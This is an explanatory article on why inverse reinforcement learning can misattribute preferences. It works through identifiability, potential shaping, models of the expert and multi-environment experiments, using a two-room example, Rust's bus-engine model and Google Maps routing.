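# Why inverse reinforcement learning can misattribute preferences: identifiability, assumptions about the expert, and what follows for learned values

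## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it is used for

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The input is a record of behaviour, such as a log of car trips. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The more the person wants to take the action for its own sake, the higher the number. Researchers call whoever is observed the expert, regardless of skill, so the expert can be a driver who takes wrong turns or a foraging animal. The methods are called inverse because they reverse reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes the reward function and a computer finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

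### Reward, policy and value

The economist John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) models a decision that Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, had to make repeatedly. In Fedor Iskhakov's teaching notes on the model, each bus comes in once a month, and Zurcher either gives it ordinary maintenance or replaces the engine. A new engine is expensive. Maintenance is cheap that month, but the engine costs more to keep running as it ages and may fail with passengers aboard.

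In this shop, the state is the engine's mileage, and the actions are "maintain" and "replace". Mileage grows by an uncertain amount between visits and returns to zero after a replacement. The probabilities of moving from one state to another are called the dynamics. States, actions and dynamics make up the environment. Preferences are represented separately by the reward function, which here is the negative of the month's costs. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "replace the engine once it passes a certain mileage". An observer could learn at most Zurcher's policy from watching him work, however long they watched.

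The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, determines how much less a delayed reward counts than an immediate one. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later.

The value of a state, V, is the total discounted reward that a decision-maker can expect from there on by acting as well as possible. The value of an action, Q, is the total for taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An equation that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman ties them together:

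Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in state s.

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next, and the sum is over all possible next states.

An example with two rooms, A and B, illustrates this. The actions are "stay" and "move", both always work, and γ = 0.9. Each step spent in B gives a reward of 1, and each step in A gives 0. Staying in B forever yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From A, the best plan is to move to B at once and stay there, which yields 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting in A for one step first yields only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving B and coming straight back yields 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than the 10 from staying.

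| Value of the action (Q) | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| in room A | 8.1 | 9 |
| in room B | 10 | 9.1 |

The best policy takes the action with the higher Q in each room: move out of A, stay in B.

The forward problem is to find the best policy given the environment, the discount factor and the reward function. Solving it can take a great deal of computing, but the resulting values are unique. In the inverse problem, an observer who knows the layout of the rooms watches someone leave A and remain in B, and has to infer the rewards that explain this behavior. The natural answer is that B is worth more than A, but that doesn't determine the specific rewards of 1 and 0.

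Even that step requires a behaviour model, an assumed link from the expert's reward function to the expert's policy. The simplest such model is an expert who always picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual method as a search in two nested loops. The inner loop solves the forward problem for a trial reward function. The outer loop compares the resulting policy with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the reward to improve the fit. The inner loop must run again after each adjustment, so the method takes a lot of computation in any environment with many states.

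### Where the inverse problem comes from

Economists were inferring preferences from choices well before computer scientists were. In their terms, a shopper who takes pears when apples are available at the same price has revealed a preference for pears. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates inverse reinforcement learning to this idea. Rudolf Kálmán posed a control engineering version of the problem in 1964, asking when a given rule for controlling a system is optimal for some cost function.

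Zurcher's case is harder than the shopper's because each choice affects later ones. An engine he doesn't replace this month will be older next month. By 1973, Daniel McFadden had worked out how to estimate preferences from one-off choices among a few options, and Rust extended the method to sequences of choices, which economists now call dynamic discrete choice. Rust also had to account for two buses with the same mileage getting different treatment, which a strictly optimal policy based on mileage alone cannot explain. The model assumes that Zurcher notices things about a bus that are missing from the economist's data, so a sound decision can look random to the economist.

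Economists infer people's preferences to predict what they will do under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has changed the tax so little that past data show little about the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from how they behaved under the high tax, then computed how the same owners would buy and trade cars under other rates. On their estimates, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

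Machine learning arrived at the same problem more than a decade after Rust. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem of determining which reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour and a model of its surroundings. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is the best one, and gave three algorithms for picking a member of that set. Two of the algorithms require the expert's whole policy, while the third needs only a limited number of observed runs. Ng and Russell wanted to use the method to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are trying to achieve.

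### Why not simply copy the actions

For the first of those uses, a programmer can instead collect pairs of situations and actions and train a model to predict the action from the situation, without assuming that the expert wants anything. This method, called imitation learning or behavioural cloning, is simpler than inferring a reward and often works.

The weakness of copying a policy is that the policy is tied to the environment in which the expert followed it. Suppose that the two actions swap effects in room A only, so that "stay" now leads to B and "move" leaves a person where they are. A copy of the old policy chooses "move" in A, stays there and earns nothing. A planner that has the true reward and knows about the change chooses "stay", reaches B and collects the full 9. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slightly different level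 of noise in the dynamics is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function carries over. This is true of the expert's actual reward, but much less certain for an inferred one.

A program that learns from a reward function can also outperform the expert. A program that copies a chess player's moves also copies the mistakes, whereas one given only the reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) can play itself until it beats every human, as chess programs have done. But chess is unusual in having a reward that anyone can write down. Rawat and Rust quote a remark by Paul Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on the right reward for training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can do both, so demonstrations are easy to collect, and the robot can use a reward inferred from them to improve through practice.

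Sometimes the researcher wants to know the reward itself. A biologist who studies how an animal searches for food, or an economist who wants to know whether a tax makes people better off, gains little from a machine that reproduces the behaviour. Ng and Russell add that a reward function is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy. In the example of the two rooms, "B is good" is shorter than a list of instructions for every room, and it would stay the same length in a building with a thousand rooms.

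### Route recommendations in Google Maps

The largest published application so far is a route recommender, which Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Rawat and Rust report that it used 110 million recorded trips and a reward function with 360 million adjustable parameters, and that it improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

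In Google's route-planning model, each stretch of road is a state, about 200 million in all, and each permitted turn is an action. The reward for driving along a stretch depends on features such as its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type, plus a separate adjustable number for each stretch. Training raises the reward of roads that travellers took and lowers the reward of roads that the current model favours but travellers avoided. After training, Google computes the reward of every stretch once, stores the results, and answers each request with an ordinary search for the path with the highest total reward.

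The reasons for learning a reward here were largely practical. A new destination changes the best turn at almost every junction but doesn't change the rewards of the roads, so one set of rewards works for every trip. A table of copied turns would need separate entries for each destination, which multiplies its size by the number of states. Barnes and colleagues also cite the known problem that the loss from plain copying can grow with the square of the length of the task. One wrong turn puts the copy on streets where it has few examples to go by, so it makes more wrong turns.

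"Quality" in these figures means the share of trips on which the traveller's route exactly matched the suggested one, as *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains, and the gains are relative. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of 15.9% over Google's previous formula, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24% gain is for scooters, mopeds and other two-wheelers. Google had no worldwide data for these, so "global" describes only the driving figure. On about half of driving trips, the traveller still took a different route from the one suggested, even if it differed by only a street.

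In Nottingham, England, Google's map had marked a road as private because of a gate, so its old formula sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never shut, and drivers regularly went through it. The model therefore learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, and the recommendations improved. That reward compensates for an error in the map; it isn't evidence that drivers like that stretch of road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what travellers truly prefer, even after considerable effort to remove bad routes from the data.

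### Imitating a person and learning what they value

For a route recommender, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the drivers' own. Skalse and Abate explain that inferred preferences only need to help reproduce the expert's behaviour when the aim is imitation, but have to be as faithful as possible when the aim is to understand what someone wants.

A learner can perform as well as an expert without identifying the expert's reward. An early paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), shows this under the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be minutes, tolls and sharp turns. If φ is the list of features and w the list of weights, then r = w · φ, and a policy's total discounted reward is w · μ, where μ lists the discounted total of each feature under that policy. A policy with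 the same μ as the expert's therefore earns the same total reward as the expert's for every possible w, including the true one. The weights the learner works with can be badly wrong without reducing its reward, as long as it stays in the environment where it matched the expert.

Learning what Zurcher values can take more than predicting what he will do. Suppose he replaces engines earlier than the repair bills seem to justify. He may hate the thought of stranding passengers, or he may overestimate the chance of a breakdown. Both explanations could predict the same orders for new engines, so a parts supplier would not need to know which was true. A successor would need to know, if he had accurate breakdown statistics and wanted to run the shop as Zurcher would have wished. He should keep replacing engines early if Zurcher hated the thought of stranding passengers, but if Zurcher had overestimated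 the risk, Zurcher would probably have been glad to stop.

Skalse and Abate trace such errors to two sources. The first is that several reward functions may fit the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour isn't enough to identify the expert's. The second is that the model of the expert's behaviour may misdescribe how preferences lead to actions, so a habit or a miscalculation can be mistaken for a preference.

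## What behaviour leaves undecided when the expert's decision rule is known

Suppose an observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the exact rule by which the expert turns rewards into actions, and can watch for as long as they like. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), if every state keeps recurring, the share of times the expert takes each action in each state converges to its true probability. The observer then knows the expert's whole policy but still cannot tell apart the many reward functions that lead to it.

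### An expert who never makes a mistake

The condition that Ng and Russell give in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is simplest when the reward depends only on the state, like the 1 for each step in room B. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, derives the condition from Bellman's equation. An optimal expert takes the action with the highest Q-value. All the actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so that reward drops out of the comparison and only the destinations matter. The expert's action a* must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

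Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

The values depend on the unknown rewards too. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P* for the table of transition probabilities when the expert follows their policy. Then V = R + γP*V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the Ng–Russell condition:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

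where Pₐ is the table of transition probabilities when the expert takes action a everywhere. The observer knows everything here except R, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities. A reward makes the expert's policy optimal exactly when it satisfies all of them.

In the two-room example, V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). Both rooms give the same inequality, V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The true rewards, 0 for A and 1 for B, satisfy it, but so do 0 and 1,000, −5 and −4, and 0 and 0.

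A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. With R = 0, the left side of the condition is 0 in any environment and for any policy. Every action is optimal for someone who is indifferent to all outcomes. A constant reward has the same effect, as Cao and colleagues note. Requiring strict inequalities would rule these cases out, but that achieves little, because a reward of 0 for A and 0.000001 for B would still pass.

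If rewards may also depend on the action, another reward that fits any policy is 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for every other action. Under this reward, the expert's only preference is to act as they already do.

### How bad the other options are

An optimal expert also reveals little about the policies they reject. Two poor policies starting in room A are never moving, which earns nothing, and moving at every step, which earns a reward of 1 every second step and is worth 4.74 in total.

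If leaving B earns −100 instead of 1, going to B and staying there is still the best plan, so an optimal expert behaves exactly as before. But moving at every step is now worth about −474, so staying in A is much better. Watching this expert can't reveal the reward for leaving B, because the expert never leaves. A learner who falls short of the best policy would need to know that reward to choose among imperfect policies.

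Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, there are two reward functions that make the same actions optimal but rank some other policies differently. They prove this by counting. With two actions, an observer can learn one of three things about each room: staying is best, moving is best, or they are equally good. Two rooms therefore allow nine possible observations, but there are infinitely many possible rankings, so different rankings must share an observation.

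Even this assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. An expert who breaks ties out of habit may never take some of them, and then the observer cannot always work out the full set of optimal policies.

### An expert who makes mistakes

A less reliable expert reveals more. A softmax expert, also called Boltzmann-rational, picks better actions more often, with probability

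π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum is over all the actions a′ available in s. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the expert picks the better action, and β = 0 means random choice. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the difference in value from the odds. In both rooms, the better action is worth 0.9 more than the other. With β = 1, the expert chooses it 71% of the time, at odds of about 2.46 to 1. The observer can recover the 0.9 by taking the natural logarithm of 2.46.

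This would settle the question about leaving B. If leaving carried a penalty of 100, the difference between staying and leaving would be 101.9, and a softmax expert would almost never leave. With the true reward, the expert leaves 29% of the time. The odds also depend on the size of the rewards. Doubling them all would raise the odds of staying to about 6 to 1, but would not change an optimal expert's behaviour. Inferring the size of the rewards requires knowing β, since a less random expert with the original rewards would produce the same odds.

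A maximum-causal-entropy expert chooses by a similar formula but plans differently. This expert maximises reward plus α times the entropy of their own choices, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. Skalse and Abate suggest that this could describe people who know that they make mistakes. Such a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that they might miss. For this expert, the value of a state is α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) instead of the largest Q-value, and 1/α replaces β. In the two rooms, with α = 1, this expert also picks the better action 71% of the time.

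Economists derive the same equations without assuming that the expert makes mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the maximum-causal-entropy formula also describes an expert who always takes the best action, but whose rewards include a momentary influence that only the expert sees and that follows a Gumbel distribution. Rust's model of Zurcher is an example. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from actions alone whether the expert chooses partly at random or has hidden reasons.

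### A reward that always fits

The odds give differences in value, but too few to determine the rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a state with |A| actions gives only |A| − 1 independent numbers. Over |S| states, the observer learns |S|(|A| − 1) numbers but needs |S||A|, which is one more per state. In the two-room example, the observer learns two numbers but needs four.

Cao and colleagues trace the shortfall to the Q-value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of where the action leads. Behaviour reveals something about the total but not how it divides. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, they prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

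r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Whatever v the observer chooses becomes the value function of the resulting reward. In the two rooms, v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 13.41 give back the true rewards of 0 and 1. But no observation favours these values over any others.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s, a) = α log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action. With α = 1, the reward in each room is −0.34 for the action the expert usually takes and −1.24 for the other. If every state is worth zero, an action's Q-value is its immediate reward, and the softmax formula turns that reward back into the observed probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so each state's value is log 1 = 0, as assumed.

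If a softmax expert plans with ordinary Q-values, a small correction is needed. We subtract the largest log-probability in each state from the log-probability of every action there, then divide by β. Without the subtraction, a state where the expert is nearly certain what to do would look better than one where they waver. In the two rooms, this gives 0 for the usual action and −0.9 for the other.

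Under either version, B is no better than A. The expert likes moving when they are in A and staying when they are in B, and doesn't mind where they end up. The same construction fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including one that comes from a nervous habit. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the expert wants what the reward describes, or that they are pursuing any goal.

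It also weakens the contrast between inferring a reward and copying a policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study methods, including maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, that look for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score, counting the entropy bonus. They prove that if such a method searches among log-probability rewards, the problem is equivalent to fitting the expert's action probabilities directly, as behavioural cloning does, so the learned reward function contains only a copy of the policy.

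### Potential shaping

The missing number for each state has a simple interpretation. Give every state a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential works like altitude. Apart from the discounting, the expert gains reward for going up and loses it for coming down. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

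[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at each later step. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every plan from s₀ loses the same amount, so the differences in value between actions stay the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that adding potential differences preserves the optimal policy. They were studying training, where programmers add rewards to guide a learning program towards its goal. A carelessly chosen bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. If a programmer adds 9 for every entry into B but subtracts nothing for leaving, a program that starts in A would earn 18 by going to B and staying, but about 52 by moving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that without further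 assumptions about the environment, any added reward that isn't a potential difference may lead to a worse policy. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, traces the result on potentials to work by Porteus in 1975.

Attaching 10 to room B and 0 to room A changes the rewards as follows.

| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added by shaping | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 |
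| New reward | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The Q-values in A remain 8.1 for staying and 9 for moving. In B, both fall by 10, to 0 for staying and −0.9 for moving. The better action's Q-value is still 0.9 higher in each room, so optimal, softmax and maximum-causal-entropy experts behave as they did before.

The new reward describes very different wants, though. The original expert enjoys being in B, while the new one gets 9 for entering B, nothing for being there, and −9 for leaving. The new expert is like someone who was thrilled to buy their house and would hate to sell it, but feels nothing about living in it.

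The log-probability reward for the softmax expert is another case of potential shaping. Using the true values as potentials, 9 for A and 10 for B, gives rewards of −0.9, 0, 0 and −0.9 in the order of the table. Giving both rooms the same potential only adds a constant to every reward; a potential of −10, for example, adds 1.

When rewards depend only on the state and the action, softmax behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping. If two reward functions produce the same softmax policy, their Q-values in a state can differ only by an amount c(s) that is the same for every action, so the state's values also differ by c(s). By Bellman's equation, a reward is the Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The two rewards must therefore differ by c(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) c(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −c.

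### Moving reward among the possible outcomes

People often care how an action turns out as well as which action they take. A reward that depends on the next state can represent this, but it adds a second kind of ambiguity. An expert who maximises expected reward responds only to the average reward over the possible next states, so changing the reward without changing that average does not affect their behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

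In an example with invented numbers, Zurcher's engines have a 10% chance of failing during the month at a certain mileage. He might count a failure as a loss of 1,000 and a month without one as no loss. Or he might dislike running an engine that old and count every month of it as a loss of 100, whether or not it fails. The average loss is 100 a month either way. If the second kind of loss rises with mileage in proportion to the chance of failure, both versions of Zurcher replace their engines at exactly the same times, even though only the first cares about the breakdowns themselves.

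In the two rooms, each action has only one possible outcome, so there is nothing to average. But a reward that depends on the next state must also be defined for outcomes that never occur, such as choosing "stay" in A and ending up in B, and those values can be anything. There are now eight unknown rewards and still only two numbers to infer them from.

### The exact results and why they are partly good news

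Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states, or a combination of the two (Theorem 45). They prove the same for maximum-causal-entropy experts (Theorem 46).

An optimal expert leaves much more open, even one who takes all the equally good actions. By Theorem 47, two rewards fit the same optimal behaviour if and only if they differ by what Skalse and Abate call an optimality-preserving transformation. One can be constructed by choosing any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state, then setting the rewards so that the expected reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state equals ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. With ψ = 0 in both rooms, moving out of A and staying in B must each earn 0, while the other two actions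 can earn any negative amount, such as −0.001 or −1,000,000.

The remaining ambiguity for softmax and maximum-causal-entropy experts does a learner no harm as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's discounted total from a given starting state, and redistribution doesn't change expected totals. All the reward functions that fit the behaviour therefore rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order. For example, starting at A and moving at every step is worth 4.74 under the true rewards. Under the reshaped rewards, the same policy receives 9, −9, 9, −9 and so on, which is also worth 4.74 after discounting.

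If the expert is optimal and reveals all the optimal actions, every reward that fits its behaviour agrees on which policies are best. These rewards can still rank the other policies differently, and Skalse and Abate expect the differences to be large in most cases.

Rewards that explain the expert's behaviour equally well are guaranteed to lead to the same actions only if the expert follows the assumed model and the learner uses the reward in the environment it came from. In a changed environment, these rewards can lead to different actions. The guarantee also covers only the choice of actions, so it doesn't help determine whether the expert likes being in B or only likes arriving there.

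### How methods pick one reward

Most software has to return a single reward function, so researchers add a criterion for choosing one from the set consistent with the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, calls this criterion a secondary objective, which varies with the application.

Maximum-margin methods choose the reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell did this with linear programming. The rule excludes the zero reward, which gives no margin. It also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because multiplying them all by ten would multiply the margin by ten. In the two rooms, with rewards that depend only on the state, the margin in each room is 0.9 × [R(B) − R(A)]. The same expert behaviour then leads to different rewards depending on the limits the programmer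 sets. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the method returns 1 for B and −1 for A, which penalises being in A, whereas a range of 0 to 1 gives the true values, 1 for B and 0 for A.

Maximum-entropy methods choose a policy first and derive the reward from it. Like *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they usually treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and match the expert's feature totals. Many policies may match these totals, and the method picks the most random one. That policy is the softmax-like response to some set of weights, and the method returns those weights as the reward.

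With few features, the weights can be unique. If the only feature is being in B, the 71% in the example gives it a weight of 1, which is correct. But an expert whose real rewards were 0, 9, 0 and −9 would behave identically, so the method would give the same weight for them too. The weight is correct for the first expert because the programmer's choice of feature had already ruled out caring about arrivals and departures. If the features are detailed enough to describe every action in every state, the weights are no longer unique.

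Some of these methods take the probability of a whole path to be proportional to the exponential of its total reward, adjusted for chance events. Cao and colleagues argue that, compared with the behaviour of an expert who plans ahead, this adds another hidden assumption, that every state has the same value, and so tacitly treats the expert as short-sighted. In the two rooms, equal values lead to log-probability rewards, and the preference for B disappears.

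Bayesian methods start with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any observation, and update it according to how well each function predicts the behaviour. Two rewards that produce the same policy predict every observation equally well, so data can never change their relative probability. If the prior makes "1 for being in B" four times as probable as "9 for entering B", the first will still be four times as probable after a million observations. Bayesian methods have the advantage that they can report the whole range of rewards that remain plausible, but a researcher who keeps only the most probable reward loses this information.

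Suppose the prior for each of the four rewards is the same bell curve centred on zero, which favours values near zero. With β = 1 and unlimited data, the most probable rewards are then about −0.47 for staying in A, 0.02 for moving out of it, 0.47 for staying in B and −0.02 for leaving. These are not the expert's true rewards, whose squares add up to 2. They are most probable because their squares add up to 0.45, the smallest total of any set that fits the data. More data of the same kind would not correct this, but watching the same expert in a different environment might.

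## Choosing what to observe so that fewer rewards fit

Some of the ambiguity in an inferred reward is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that depend only on the state. They call two reward functions equivalent if both make the same policies optimal in every environment with those states. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives an equivalent function. No experiment can distinguish equivalent functions, and Amin and Singh argue that none needs to. They remove this ambiguity, which they call representational, by rescaling the rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Experiments also can't rule out that the expert is indifferent between all states, so Amin and Singh require a method to be correct only for experts who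 prefer some states to others.

The rest of the ambiguity is experimental, meaning that several rewards fit the behaviour seen so far, but observing the expert in some other environment would distinguish them. In the two-room example, an optimal expert's behaviour implies R(B) ≥ R(A). If the expert is not indifferent between the rooms, all such rewards can be rescaled to 0 for A and 1 for B, so one environment is enough. With a third room, C, the observer would also have to find out where C's reward lies between those of A and B, which may take more than one environment.

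### Questions for an optimal expert

An optimal expert's choices don't show how much better one action is than another, so they constrain the reward only through inequalities, like those in the Ng–Russell condition. Observing the expert in a new environment adds more inequalities, and the rewards that remain possible are those that satisfy all of them.

In Amin and Singh's method, an experimenter chooses environments so that the expert's choices narrow the range of possible rewards. In their idealised case, the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, and first has the expert choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst. In every other state, the expert then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Suppose C is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, B. The expert accepts a 50%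 chance of B, so C is worth at most 0.5, and refuses a 25% chance, so C is worth at least 0.25. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth. The experimenter can offer a different gamble in every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control over the environment unrealistic. They also study an experimenter who must choose environments from a fixed list and always picks the one that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of rewards that still fit. To come within ε of the best guarantee possible with n environments, this experimenter needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

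Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also like a square y that it passes on the way. Moving the walls can settle this. If the agent heads for y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4 steps away, then y is rewarding too. In their tests on 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 1,300 ways of inferring these rewards from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 on average for the square it misjudged most.

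### A second environment for a noisy expert

The policy of a noisy, maximum-causal-entropy expert gives equations that the reward must satisfy. In a single environment, these equations leave one free number per state, v(s). A second environment has its own free numbers, w(s), but the reward must be the same in both. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors, at most one reward function, up to a constant, fits both policies.

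The swapped version of the two rooms, in which "stay" and "move" trade effects in A only, is different enough from the original. With α = 1, the expert in the original version chooses "move" in A 71% of the time and "stay" 29% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.34 and −1.24. After the swap, the expert chooses "stay" in A 71% of the time and "move" 29% of the time. In B, the expert chooses "stay" 71% of the time in both versions. Setting the reward inferred from the original version (left) equal to the one inferred from the swapped version (right) gives one equation for each action.

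"Stay" in A: −1.24 + v(A) − 0.9v(A) = −0.34 + w(A) − 0.9w(B)

"Move" in A: −0.34 + v(A) − 0.9v(B) = −1.24 + w(A) − 0.9w(A)

"Stay" in B: −0.34 + v(B) − 0.9v(B) = −0.34 + w(B) − 0.9w(B)

"Move" in B: −1.24 + v(B) − 0.9v(A) = −1.24 + w(B) − 0.9w(A)

The equation for "stay" in B gives v(B) = w(B), and the one for "move" in B then gives v(A) = w(A). Both equations for A then reduce to v(B) = v(A) + 1, so only v(A) remains free. The reward is k for either action in A and k + 1 for either action in B, where k = 0.1v(A) − 1.24. The true reward has k = 0, and every other solution adds k to all four numbers.

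This rules out the reward of 0, 9, 0 and −9 that potential shaping produced earlier. An expert who earned 9 for choosing "move" in A would choose it almost every time after the swap, because doing so would earn 9 at every step.

That conclusion assumes that the expert is rewarded for the action itself. If they earn 9 for entering B and −9 for going back to A, whichever action leads there, they will choose "stay" in A after the swap, because it now takes them to B. Someone who enjoys being in B would behave the same way. Potential shaping of this kind leaves behaviour unchanged under any dynamics, so we cannot tell by changing the dynamics whether a person likes being in B or only arriving there.

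Changing the discount factor can distinguish someone who enjoys being in B from someone who enjoys entering it. When γ = 0.9, either person loses 0.9 by arriving a step late and would choose the better action 71% of the time. When γ = 0.5, the person who enjoys being in B loses only 0.5 and would choose the better action 62% of the time. At this discount factor, the person who enjoys entering B loses 4.5 by waiting a step longer for a reward of 9, and would choose the better action 99% of the time.

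### Testing whether two environments are enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement of Cao and colleagues into a test that a computer can run. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| equations for the 2|S| unknown values of v and w. The coefficients form a matrix with one block of rows for each action a:

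[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , −(I − γ₂T²ₐ) ],

where I is the identity matrix, T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent equations. Two environments fix the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The two rooms pass, with three independent equations for four unknowns.

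Many pairs of environments pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring square (20% of the time in one and 40% in the other).

But observing experts in more environments can't fully identify the reward if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. An extra reward of 5 on every sunny day would not change an expert's choices, because nothing they do brings more sun. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that experts beyond the fourth added no information, and the reward was still not unique. The inferred reward nevertheless led to the right policy under new wind patterns. This ambiguity is harmless when choosing actions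 for the expert, but it prevents us from learning how much the expert enjoys sunshine.

When the observed environments don't provide enough information to identify the reward, assumptions about its form can supply the rest. In a model of a firm's investment with random changes in productivity, two environments gave 552 independent equations, but 799 were needed. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and new investment, the data determined all three weights exactly.

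Passing the test may also help little when the observer must estimate the probabilities from data. Cao and colleagues warn that some systems of equations magnify small errors. Suppose the actions in A swap effects on only one step in a hundred. The rank is still 3, but the observer now finds the difference between v(B) and v(A) by dividing by 0.9 × 0.01. A 1% error in the estimated probability of choosing "stay" in A can then throw that difference off by about 1, as much as the difference itself.

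### Choosing environments when demonstrations are expensive

A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding where to request the next demonstration. The rule assumes a maximum-causal-entropy expert with a known level of randomness, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

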